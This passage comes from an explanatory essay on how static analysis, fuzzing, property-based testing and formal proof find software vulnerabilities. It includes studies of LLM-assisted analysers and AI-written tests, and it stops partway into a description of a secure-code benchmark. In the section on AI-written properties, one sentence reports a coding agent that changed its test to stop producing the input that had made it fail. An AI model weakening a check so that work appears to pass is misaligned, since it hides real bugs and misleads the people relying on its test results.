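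A rule written to catch one known flaw will catch it, so this success is weak evidence that the tool would catch the next Heartbleed. As Regehr notes, a tool that flagged every line would catch it too, so the value of the new rule depends on how many false alarms it adds. That was still uncertain, partly because a tool has to decide when a check makes a tainted number safe. If the program tests only that the number is below some enormous limit, the check may be worthless, like the cleaning function that deletes one "../".

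Heartbleed is also a partial exception to the grid that West and Hoole presented in 2012, in which off-the-shelf tools find flaws that are generic and explicit in the code. The rule against reading past the end of a buffer is generic, and the faulty copy was explicit in the code, but the tools missed the flaw because they could not connect the copy with input from the network.

### A missing permission check

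Heartbleed at least had a dangerous line. The clinic's record page has none:

```
function show_record(number, user):
    record = find_record(number)
    return page(record)
```

A taint analyser can easily follow the visitor's number into "find_record", but a page that looks up records by number is supposed to pass it there. A rule against doing so would also flag the public library's catalogue and a large share of all web pages. The secure version adds one line, which returns an error unless the record belongs to the user. The tool has no basis for requiring that line, because the code doesn't specify that records belong to patients or that a doctor may open all of them.

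A developer at the clinic could supply the missing policy as a custom rule that every route from a visitor's request to a patient's record must pass through a function called "may_open". The tool can then search the control-flow graph for a route that avoids it, which is far easier than tracing Heartbleed's length value through OpenSSL. However, this confirms only that the program calls "may_open", so the page will pass the check even if that function always returns true.

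The tool might also infer the policy from the rest of the program. If 19 pages call "may_open" before displaying a record and a twentieth doesn't, the twentieth may be missing the check. But this method misses the bug if the developers forgot the check everywhere, and it raises a false alarm if the twentieth page is the clinic's public list of doctors.

There is a little data on how well tools detect this kind of flaw. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested five free tools on code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Of the 38 changes behind access-control vulnerabilities, only one received a warning of the matching type in a vulnerable function. The paper's example of this type of warning is a possible information leak. With so few changes, the true rate could be as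 high as about 14 per cent. Access control in C programs may also differ from the clinic's problem, but there is no obvious reason why tools would do better on a rule that only the clinic knows.

### How many known vulnerabilities tools find

For years, researchers tested these tools mainly on artificial flaws, often small changes to a single instruction. Infer, a free analyser from Meta, found 79 per cent of the vulnerabilities in four categories of one such collection. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested Infer and five other tools on 192 real vulnerabilities, and Infer was among the three that found the fewest.

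Lipp and colleagues tested the tools on 27 programs with 1.15 million lines of code. Tools often report where a flaw takes effect rather than the mistake that caused it, so the researchers matched warnings to whole functions. Under the loosest criterion, a tool counted as finding a vulnerability if it reported anything in at least one affected function. Under the strictest, it had to report every affected function and name the right class of weakness.

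| | Missed on the loosest criterion | Missed on the strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool | 47% | 80% |
| Best combination of tools | 30% | 69% |

The best single tool was a commercial product that the researchers did not name. CodeQL, a free-to-study analyser whose rules are written as database queries, produced no output for one group of programs after more than two weeks, so it scored zero on 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities. Its overall result therefore reflects this failure as well as any weakness in its rules.

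Combining tools is less attractive than the table suggests. On the loosest criterion, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool but flagged an extra 15 per cent of all functions. With 55,203 functions in the programs, that means inspecting about 8,300 more, or roughly 240 for each additional vulnerability. Some of those functions may contain undiscovered flaws, but a great many would have to for the extra inspection to be worthwhile.

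Charoenwet and colleagues tested five tools at the stage when a reviewer might use them, on 815 code changes that contributed to 319 published vulnerabilities. The researchers could locate the vulnerable functions in 697 of the changes. Flawfinder, which simply searches for names, did best, giving a warning in at least one vulnerable function in 52 per cent of changes. Together, the five tools did so in 541 of the 697, or 78 per cent.

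The researchers examined 400 of the 7,564 warnings in vulnerable functions by hand. They found that 76 per cent were irrelevant to the vulnerability, 7 per cent were relevant to both the vulnerability and the line it was on, and the rest were partly relevant. The 541 changes had an average of 14 warnings each in their vulnerable functions, so at that rate about one warning per change was relevant. Since relevant warnings probably cluster in some changes, the tools described the actual flaw in fewer than 78 per cent of changes, perhaps far fewer.

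A rule can be too narrow to catch the kind of vulnerability it was written for. CodeQL had rules for improper checking of security certificates, but it missed a change with this mistake because the rules looked for particular text patterns or OpenSSL functions, and the program used Windows functions.

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers and found that most target a limited set of weaknesses, that the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable, and that their makers evaluate them on custom benchmarks too small for firm conclusions. A five-year exercise by NIST (2023) found that tools' effectiveness varied considerably with the test case and with the class and complexity of the bug, so a single detection rate for static analysis is close to meaningless.

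### The same question for functional bugs

Tools seem to do much worse on functional bugs. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular analysers (Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs) on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. Together the tools found 27, or less than 5 per cent.

But the researchers also counted differently. Of 5,247 warnings, they kept only the 153 that were on lines the repair changed or that disappeared after the repair, then read each one to decide whether it described the bug. In one case, a multiplication function gave wrong results for some numbers. A tool had flagged the right place, but only because the programmer had left out an optional label. If they had counted warnings by location alone, this one would have been scored as a success.

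An earlier study by Thung and colleagues counted a bug as found if a tool flagged its location, and concluded that tools found between 50 and 95 per cent of bugs. Habib and Pradel point out that one of those tools flagged up to 57 per cent of all lines.

| Study | Flaws | What counted as found | Found by all tools or the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | 192 vulnerabilities | Any warning in an affected function | 70% |
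| Charoenwet and colleagues | 697 changes behind vulnerabilities | Any warning in a vulnerable function | 78% |
| Thung and colleagues | Functional bugs | A warning on a line the repair changed | 50–95% |
| Habib and Pradel | 594 functional bugs | A person agreed that the warning described the bug | 5% |

Differences in how the studies counted detections could explain nearly all of the tools' apparent 17-fold advantage on vulnerabilities between the second row and the last. Tools seemed to find most flaws of either kind when researchers accepted a warning for being in the right place, but when people read the warnings, few were about the flaw. The studies also differ in programming language and tools, and the C studies included several tools aimed at security.

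Two studies of Java allow a fairer comparison. Charoenwet and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Li and colleagues in which seven security tools together detected 12.7 per cent of 165 real vulnerabilities with the correct type. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java*, ran six tools on 1,425 bugs and compared the warnings before and after each repair. Detection rates for individual tools ranged from 0.3 to 10.2 per cent. The results are similar, but the first is for a group of tools and the second is for single tools, and the studies used different criteria for detection. They do not support the idea that vulnerabilities in general are harder than functional bugs for static analysis to detect, and they hardly support the opposite.

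The reasons for the misses are easier to compare. Habib and Pradel inspected 20 of the bugs that all three tools missed, and 14 were specific to the application, such as a forgotten special case in its algorithm. It was hard to tell from the code whether the behaviour was intended, as it was with the clinic's record page.

More rules might help with both. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (Never Work in Theory, 2023) summarises a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza rewrote problems that human reviewers had found as rules, and estimated that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of all bugs. That estimate covers bugs somebody could write a rule for after seeing them, and doesn't measure how many of those rules anyone could have written beforehand.

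### Why a good tool gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and a tool catches 80 per cent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. That would be an excellent result by the standards of the studies above.

| | Vulnerable functions | Other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or about 14 per cent. In general, if a share p of functions is vulnerable, and the tool flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

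pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p. In the programs that Lipp and colleagues tested, 223 of the 55,203 functions, about 0.4 per cent, had a vulnerability from the benchmark. At that rate, 6 per cent of the same tool's alarms would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to functional bugs, but those are probably more common. If 500 of the 10,000 functions had functional bugs and a tool detected them with the same accuracy, it would give 400 true alarms and 475 false ones, so 46 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A developer could reasonably find the bug reports worth reading and the vulnerability reports a nuisance, even though the two tools were equally accurate. This is one of the few reasons vulnerabilities are harder to detect that depends only on their rarity.

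Alarms that are right 14 per cent of the time are still useful. A reviewer who reads flagged functions will find a vulnerability in about one in seven, compared with one in a hundred if she picks functions at random. But if the alarms come in random order, there is a 22 per cent chance that the first ten are all false, and she may well stop there. A commenter on Regehr's post who had worked on an early analyser called PREfix said that 99 per cent of the alarms from its first taint analysis were false, but that one of the real bugs was in system-level encryption code.

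Lipp and colleagues cite a survey of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77 per cent used at least one static analyser, so developers do not reject the tools outright, but they do complain about the alarms. Charoenwet and colleagues, citing earlier research on what developers want from such tools, warn that a rate of irrelevant warnings as high as 76 per cent can seriously hinder code review. They did not watch developers reading warnings, so their own data show only that many of the warnings were irrelevant.

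Sorting the warnings helps somewhat. When Charoenwet and colleagues put functions with the most CodeQL warnings per line first, a reviewer had to read 13 per cent less code in harmless functions before reaching a vulnerable one. Sorting by the severity the tool assigns, as developers usually do, generally brought smaller gains. A busy team that reads only the "high severity" warnings may therefore not be choosing the best ones to review first.

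### Language models that write the rules

Static analysis tools miss many vulnerabilities because nobody has written the rules to find them, and raise many false alarms because they lack context. Large language models can now supply some of the missing rules and context. *vEcho* (2026) describes how IRIS, a system by Li, Dutta and Naik, does this in three steps. First, the model examines the functions that a program uses and labels sources and sinks. CodeQL then runs an ordinary taint analysis with those labels. Finally, the model reviews each path that CodeQL reports and rejects those it judges to be false alarms. If a program used an obscure archive library, the first step could label the archive's entry names as untrusted even if no toolmaker had heard of the library.

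*Less Is More: Measuring How LLM Involvement Affects Chatbot Accuracy in Static Analysis* (2026) reports that IRIS found 55 of a set of real Java vulnerabilities, while CodeQL alone found 27 and produced more false positives. Both used the same analysis engine, which is fairly direct evidence that CodeQL had missed vulnerabilities partly because labels were missing, and not only because data is difficult to follow. IRIS used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so current models may do better. They may also have been trained on some of these published vulnerabilities, which would inflate their results.

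IRIS uses CodeQL's engine and shares its limits. *QLCoder* (2025) notes that IRIS fills in templates taken from CodeQL's existing queries, so it covers only the types of weakness those templates describe. *vEcho* adds that the model is given only the isolated path when it judges an alarm. Both criticisms come from papers on rival systems, but they follow from IRIS's design.

Its successors give the model more to do. QLCoder has the model write complete queries. All of them compiled, and 53.4 per cent succeeded on the same set of Java vulnerabilities. Letting the model compile and run queries without restriction made the results worse, because it did so too often. MoCQ, the system in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025), gives the model a reduced version of the query language and feeds back the results, for up to 1,000 rounds per vulnerability.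 KNighter uses the fix for one known flaw to write a checker for similar ones, much as Coverity's engineers did by hand after Heartbleed.

The test of MoCQ is the most informative of these because it separates the effect of the queries from the effect of the labels, which mark sources and sinks. On 132 Java vulnerabilities, the MoCQ paper tried both CodeQL's own queries and generated ones with CodeQL's labels and with those from IRIS. The generated queries did better than CodeQL's with either set of labels, and better still with IRIS's. So CodeQL's built-in rules covered too few sources and sinks, and too few patterns of misuse.

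A model that filters alarms can raise the proportion that are correct, but it can also remove true ones. Suppose it rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms in the earlier example and 10 per cent of the true ones. This leaves 72 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 59 per cent are correct, up from 14. Most teams would welcome that improvement, but the tool now misses 28 vulnerabilities instead of 20, and a developer who reads only the filtered report cannot see the eight that the model removed.

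None of this supplies the clinic's policy. A language model may well infer from the word "patient" that the records are private, but IRIS cannot represent that inference because it labels only sources and sinks.

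## Checking properties by running code and by proof

Some rules that do not fit a static analyser's sources and sinks are easy to write as properties. For example, every file the archive function writes must lie inside the destination folder. Developers can check such properties by running the code or by proof.

### A property in place of an expected answer

An ordinary test pairs one input with one expected result. The security test for the archive function supplied one malicious name and checked that one particular file did not appear, so it passed a repair that deleted only the first "../". A property-based test draws its inputs at random from a generator and uses an oracle that applies to all of them:

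```
test files_stay_inside:
    repeat 100 times:
        name = random_part() + "/" + random_part() + "/f.txt"
        before = files_outside("/srv/uploads/42")
        unpack({name: "x"}, "/srv/uploads/42")
        assert files_outside("/srv/uploads/42") == before
```

Here "random_part" returns "..", "a" or "b" with equal probability, and "files_outside" lists every file outside the user's folder, with its contents. One name in three starts with ".." and leads out of the folder, so the original function fails almost immediately. The faulty repair also fails, because one name in nine is "../../f.txt", which the repair turns into "../f.txt". The file then lands in "/srv/uploads", a location the developer did not have to predict.

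Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form as

for all x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

where f is the program, X is the set of its possible inputs, P is the property, and pre(x) means that x is an input the program is supposed to handle. The test checks this on a sample of inputs. In functional testing, a failure on an input outside pre(x) is usually a false alarm, since a function that promises to sort numbers may do anything with a photograph. In security testing, the threat model determines what pre(x) has to include. For a website that accepts uploads, that is every archive anyone can build.

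The generator matters as much as the property. If it chose every character of a name at random from a set of 64, one name in 262,144 would begin with "../", and 100 runs would almost certainly find nothing. Even the better generator never produces "../421/x", so the repair that left out the final slash would pass the test. Someone still has to think of the kinds of input an attacker might send, but doesn't have to work out the result of each one.

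A property can also be too weak. A version of "unpack" that writes nothing passes the test above. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that drops some elements but still passes a check that its output is in order. So "unpack" also needs a functional property, for example that unpacking an archive with harmless names produces exactly the files it contains.

### Fuzzing with coverage feedback

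The inputs that a fuzzer generates may be malformed, as Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) note in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*. Most fuzzers need neither a handwritten generator nor a property specific to the program. They alter existing inputs and watch for crashes. The popular fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer also record which parts of the program each input reaches:

```
saved = a few sample files
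repeat:
    input = mutate(pick_one(saved))
    result = run(program, input)
    if result.crashed: report(input)
    else if result.reached_new_code: add input to saved
```

Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with PACK, and checks those letters one at a time. A fuzzer that tries random files will need about 4.3 billion runs to pass the check. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the first file it finds that begins with P, because that file reaches the comparison with A. If it starts from a four-byte file with no correct letters, and each run changes one random byte of a randomly chosen saved file, it will need about 10,000 runs on average.

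Coverage doesn't help in this way with the image program that reserves no memory when a caption's length is the largest 32-bit number. Every length follows the same path through the addition, so coverage doesn't show whether a fuzzer is getting close to the bad one. Fuzzers partly compensate by trying extreme values, as careful testers do.

### How AddressSanitizer detects a bad access

A C program that writes past the end of a buffer often keeps running, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes can miss the error. Sanitizers expose such errors by inserting assertions into the program, as Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing*. The best known is AddressSanitizer, which makes the compiler add a check before each memory access.

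AddressSanitizer keeps a table with one entry for every eight bytes of memory. An entry of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes, an entry from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many from the start, and a negative entry means that it may use none. The tool also leaves a forbidden zone around each buffer. For a buffer of 13 bytes, the table looks like this:

| Bytes, counted from the start of the buffer | Entry | Meaning |
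|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 | All eight usable |
| 8 to 15 | 5 | First five usable |
| 16 to 23 | negative | Forbidden zone |

Before the program writes one byte, the added code finds the entry and compares it with the byte's position in its group of eight. Byte 12 is at position 4 in its group, counting from 0, which is less than the entry's value of 5, so the write goes ahead. Byte 13 is at position 5, so the sanitizer stops the program and reports the line responsible.

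When a program releases memory, AddressSanitizer sets the entries for that memory to negative values and delays reusing the space, so a later access also stops the program. Reviewers in Chromium OS missed nearly all flaws of this kind. The sanitizer only needs a run that reaches both the release and the later access, so it does not have to connect them by reading the code.

The method still misses some errors. If a program writes past the forbidden zone into another valid buffer, the table shows nothing wrong. Programs also run at roughly half speed with AddressSanitizer, so developers normally use it for testing and not in released software.

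### What OSS-Fuzz finds

By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, had helped developers identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, analysed 61,444 closed OSS-Fuzz reports from 559 projects and found that the service had labelled 23.48 per cent of them vulnerabilities. The proportion was similar five months after the launch, when Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, counted 264 potential vulnerabilities among just over 1,000 bugs.

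About three quarters of the bugs these fuzzers find are therefore not vulnerabilities by the service's label. The label depends partly on the threat model. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in which 52 per cent mainly harmed availability, for example by making the program crash or run out of memory. Such a bug is an annoyance in a photo editor on someone's own computer, but it may breach the security policy of a public server if any stranger can trigger it.

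The share also varies by programming language. It was 46.3 per cent in Java projects and below 10 per cent in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Nearly all the Java vulnerabilities were of medium severity, while most in C, C++, Go, Python and Rust were high or critical, so the Java figure does not mean that Java programs are more dangerous. Java was also the only language with reports of failed protection mechanisms, so differences in what the fuzzers check may explain part of the gap.

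Google's Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz as near zero. They are promoting their own service and give no count, but the claim is plausible because each report comes from an input that made the program misbehave. Static analysis does not guarantee this. However, the study of 23,907 bugs found that 13 per cent of reported issues could not be reproduced, often because they depended on timing or uninitialised memory.

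False negatives are a bigger problem. A sanitizer cannot detect an error in a line that never runs, and Shirai and colleagues found that the fuzzers ran a median of less than 10 per cent of recently changed code in C, C++, Java and Rust projects.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

Ross Anderson's model of attackers and defenders assumed that every bug takes the same average time to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time and found that, in practice, each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more computing power.

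Their explanation uses a simple model. If flaw i appears in a random input with probability p_i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = the sum over all i of [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ].

Finding each further flaw takes more machines because the p_i differ widely. Suppose a program has flaws that take an average of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to find, and so on. Each doubling of the number of machines then exposes about one more flaw in the same amount of time.

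In a benchmark of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, the number of extra vulnerabilities found rose almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. The returns were even worse in some larger programs. For example, 64 machines covered no more of the network analyser Wireshark's code in 45 minutes than eight did. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which coverage also grew roughly logarithmically.

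Finding the same flaws faster takes much less additional computing power than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk estimate that 512 machines would cut the average time to find the benchmark's vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute. They calculated this by dividing the recorded times by 512 rather than running 512 machines, and they assumed that the machines could share their discoveries without overhead.

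They also imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then tries 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once Google fixes those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. They give an attacker with five million machines about a 15 per cent chance of finding one, but their own law implies a higher chance. Five million is twice Google's 2.5 million, and on a logarithmic scale, doubling is 15 per cent of the way to the hundredfold increase that finds five more bugs. The attacker can therefore expect to find 0.75 bugs, which means a roughly even chance of finding at least one.

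The result still favours defenders more than Anderson's model does. A team that fuzzes its program first removes the flaws that are easy to find, and an attacker with the same fuzzer then needs much more effort to find the next one. That advantage disappears if the attacker's fuzzer reaches different code or uses a different oracle. FuzzingBrain, an AI-based project that searches for vulnerabilities, repaired some broken harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The repairs exposed a 25-year-old error in OpenSSL, even though the library had been fuzzed for a long time.

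None of this shows that vulnerabilities are harder to find than functional bugs. Böhme and Falk found the same pattern for crashes of any kind and for reaching new code that has no flaw.

### Why a fuzzer misses a missing permission check

Fuzzers are best at finding errors that sanitizers can detect. Shirai and colleagues cite a test of 13 fuzzers on more than 100 vulnerabilities that researchers had injected into C and C++ programs. The fuzzers did best on memory corruption and mismanaged resources, and worse on errors in numerical calculations.

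The flaw in the clinic's record page causes no memory error, so a fuzzer that triggers it doesn't report it. Coverage doesn't help either, because the flaw is a missing check, which gives the fuzzer no new code to reach.

A developer who knows the clinic's rule can write it as a property:

```
repeat 100 times:
    a, b = two_different_patients()
    reply = request_record(b.number, logged_in_as = a)
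    assert reply == "not allowed"
```

The original page fails on the first attempt because nearly every input breaks the rule. A complete test would also include doctors, who may open their own patients' records, and the clinic would have to say which patients each doctor has.

Fuzzing can detect more than memory errors when the rule being checked applies to almost all programs. Google extended OSS-Fuzz to do this in 2022. For example, a tool can plant a harmless command in an input and raise an alarm if the program runs it, since hardly any program should run commands from an uploaded file. A tool for path traversal could watch for writes outside a given folder. There is no comparable check for whether a patient may open a particular record.

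### Running two copies to find a leak

A leak like the one in the clinic's forgotten-password page does not show up in any single run, but a test can run the page twice with different secrets and the same public input:

```
patients = random_list_without(address)
reply_1  = forgot_password(address, patients)
reply_2  = forgot_password(address, patients + [address])
assert reply_1 == reply_2
```

The leaking page fails because the two replies differ. This technique, called self-composition, turns the rule about secrets into an ordinary assertion about two copies of the program, so any tool that can check assertions, whether by random testing or by proof, can look for leaks.

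The test must compare only what the stranger can see. The second run also sends an email, but it goes to the owner of the address, so it leaks nothing to anyone else. If the threat model includes a stranger who measures response times, the test should also compare how much work each run does, for example by counting instructions, because clock times vary too much from run to run.

Harmless differences between the two runs can cause false alarms. If the page displays the time or a random code, the developer has to give both runs the same clock and the same random numbers. Some pages also have to reveal part of a secret, such as a login page that shows whether a password is correct, so their policies need an exception for that information. Size is another problem for proofs, because a program with 1,000 possible routes through its code has a million pairs of routes.

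Testers sometimes write such comparisons without thinking of them as security tests. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, one AI-written test checks that a language-model server gives the same response to a request whatever other requests it is handling. If the test fails, the server may have a numerical bug, or one customer's text may be influencing the response to another customer.

### Proving a short function safe

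A proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions. It needs a precondition, which must be true before a function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Each loop also needs an invariant, a statement that remains true every time the loop repeats. This function copies n bytes into a buffer:

```
function copy(buffer, input, n):
    requires  0 <= n <= length(buffer)  and  n <= length(input)
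    ensures   the first n bytes of buffer and input are equal
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        invariant  0 <= i <= n
        invariant  the first i bytes of buffer and input are equal
        buffer[i] = input[i]
        i = i + 1
```

The proof that the function stays within both buffers takes three steps:

1. At the start, i is 0 and n is at least 0, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
2. Inside the loop, i is also less than n. The precondition makes n no larger than either buffer, so position i exists in both.
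3. The loop then adds 1 to i, which was less than n, so i is still at most n.

This argument uses only the invariant about the range of i. Proving that the copy is correct also requires the other invariant, that the first i bytes match. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the first n bytes match. For this function, memory safety is therefore easier to prove than functional correctness, and proving it requires no knowledge of what the bytes are for.

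The precondition requires whoever calls the function to show that n is no larger than either buffer. This could not have been shown for the server code behind Heartbleed, because n was whatever number the client had sent.

### Searching for the bad input with a solver

Bounded model checking needs no invariants. A tool translates the program into a formula that is true exactly when some run breaks the property, then passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the caption in the image file, the formula is

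size = (length + 1) mod 2³² and length > size.

A solver can quickly return the only answer, a length of 4,294,967,295, which a million random tests would almost certainly miss.

The method is "bounded" because the tool copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times instead of reasoning about every possible repetition. If the developer sets the limit at ten, the tool either finds a violation in archives with up to ten entries or proves that none exists. It misses a flaw that appears only with the eleventh entry, unless it also checks whether the loop can run longer than the limit.

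White-box fuzzers also use solvers. As Böhme and Cadar describe, these fuzzers work out the conditions an input must meet to follow a particular path through a program, then solve for an input that meets them. The main obstacle is the number of paths, since thirty "if" statements in a row can create more than a billion.

### What seL4 proves and assumes

The best-known proof of a whole system is for seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core that controls what each program may access). According to seL4, the proofs show that its C code does exactly what the specification requires "and nothing more". This rules out the unspecified side effects that ordinary functional tests miss. For some configurations, further proofs show that one application cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.

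These proofs also rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other kinds of coding error. The project reports no functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the first correctness proof in 2009. This is the project's own account, but CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, has been tested independently. Researchers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no wrong-code errors in its 2011 development version, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

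The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C at the time, so the team verified fewer than 500 lines per person-year. Few companies would spend that much effort on a payroll program whose requirements change every month.

*seL4*, the published account of that proof, states that it assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The developers have since removed the compiler from the list on some processors by checking the finished machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

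- The kernel includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code that the proof does not cover.
- The hardware must behave as the model predicts, including its memory caches.
- Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.
- The proof that secrets stay secret applies only to the channels in the model, which does not include timing.

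Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 project has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and code that relied on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. It has also found defects in configurations that no proof covers, such as the multicore version. The project does not say whether an attacker could have exploited any of them.

The timing assumption means a proved system can leak information even when every line of code matches its specification. A program might learn another program's secret by measuring how long its own operations take, and this would not contradict the proof because the proved property does not cover timing. The project still runs hundreds of tests on each code change, partly to check that the specification describes what its developers want.

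The repaired archive function could have a similar problem. A proof that "canonical" returns a path inside the folder would be correct only for the moment the function runs. If another process can replace part of that path with a symbolic link before "write" begins, the file may land outside the folder.

### Properties written by AI systems

Developers rarely write properties because doing so takes time and knowledge of the program. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 instead. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran tests, and decided which failures were real bugs. It produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including compilers and databases.

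The percentage of valid results depended on how much filtering had already taken place:

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naziri and colleagues | 30 test failures, before filtering | 9 real (30%) |
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 reports from the 80% that a model ranked highest | 28 valid (56%) |
| Maaz and colleagues | The 21 reports with the top score | 18 valid (86%) |
| Naziri and colleagues | 180 bugs reported after an AI agent and then people had filtered them | 109 confirmed, 3 rejected, 68 pending |

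The other 21 failures in the first row were false alarms, including some from tests for behaviour that the documentation does not specify. With only 30 failures sampled, the true share of real ones could be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent. An older system that writes tests without running them had 4 real failures out of 30, but the samples are too small to confirm that it performs worse.

Judging whether a report is valid is difficult. Two of the researchers on the 2025 study scored the 50 reports separately and agreed only weakly before discussing them. They considered 32 per cent both valid and worth reporting. One report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter and sometimes returns a day other than Sunday. It seemed safe to assume that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the maintainers said the behaviour was intentional and came from a difference between calendars.

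Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. They assumed that 56 per cent of all 984 reports were valid, but their sample excluded the fifth of reports that the model ranked lowest, so the true cost was probably somewhat higher. On the same spending, each bug worth reporting cost about $17.

A fuzzer watching for crashes would miss most of the 180 bugs in the 2026 study. Only 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, and the rest were wrong results. For example, according to the manual of the job scheduler cronie, a certain setting runs a job every second day starting with Sunday, but a program that lists the planned times also included midnight on Monday. Maintainers confirmed 65 previously unreported bugs. On two compilers, the specialised fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common.

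AI-written properties can also be too weak. One test for the PostgreSQL database discards any query that the server rejects, so it can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries. In another case, the agent reported a failure and then changed its test to stop producing the input that caused the failure. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures such misses using bugs that a language model proposed and people reviewed. It contains 100 problems in 40 Python libraries, and the best agent found 83 per cent of the bugs. Every bug violated a property that an agent could derive from the documentation, so the rate for unstated policies would probably be lower.

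Neither bug-hunting study reports how many of its bugs were vulnerabilities, and the agent's instructions were poorly suited to finding them. One instruction was to "Only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have", which reduces false alarms but excludes unwritten rules. Another was to leave out some valid inputs if necessary to avoid invalid ones, but attackers are likely to send invalid inputs. A security tester would have to reverse both instructions and could expect more false alarms.

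### Harnesses and proofs written by AI systems

To test a library, a fuzzer needs a harness that turns random bytes into sensible calls to the library's functions. Google began using language models to write harnesses in 2023, and Kilian and Ingram say this increased coverage and exposed new vulnerabilities in programs such as OpenSSL. In 2024, Google announced a total of 26 vulnerabilities, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

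FuzzingBrain reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, most of them through checks of existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. These are the team's own figures. The 69 per cent confirmed is a minimum for the share that were valid, because an unconfirmed report may be wrong or unread.

A bad harness can cause false alarms or missed bugs. If it calls a function in a way the library forbids, the resulting crash is a false alarm. If it never reaches the code worth testing, the fuzzer may run for years without a crash, and the developers may take this as a sign that the library is secure. The agents that wrote property-based tests had an easier task because Naziri and colleagues supplied the harnesses for databases, compilers and system software. Each harness took about half an hour to write with a language model's help.

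A proof checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it, so a team can have a language model write proofs without having to trust the model. But the checker cannot determine whether the specification is the one the team needs. If the clinic asked a model to specify and verify its record page, the model might prove that the page always returns the record with the requested number. That proof would be correct, but the page would still let any patient read another patient's diagnosis.

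## How secure AI-written code is when it works

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the code that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot suggested in security-relevant situations was vulnerable. Copilot then completed a few lines at a time. Coding agents now write whole features, run them and fix what fails, so their code usually works, and many users check only that it does. In vibe coding, for example, a user describes what the software should do, tries out the result and seldom reads the code.

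*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often working AI-written code is also secure. The researchers had six leading AI models rebuild parts of programs where people had once made a security mistake, then tested whether each result worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

### How a vulnerability becomes a task

The benchmark has 150 scenarios, each with one known vulnerability and its repair. The vulnerabilities in 115 of them have CVE numbers. Five security experts made the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their companies' own code. The researchers turned each scenario into three tasks by removing different amounts of code, which gave 450 tasks in seven languages.

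| Task | What the agent has to write | Average length of the removed code |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that the repair changed | 155 lines |
| File | The whole files that the repair changed | 1,782 lines |
| Repository | The whole program, or a large part of it | 4,120 lines |

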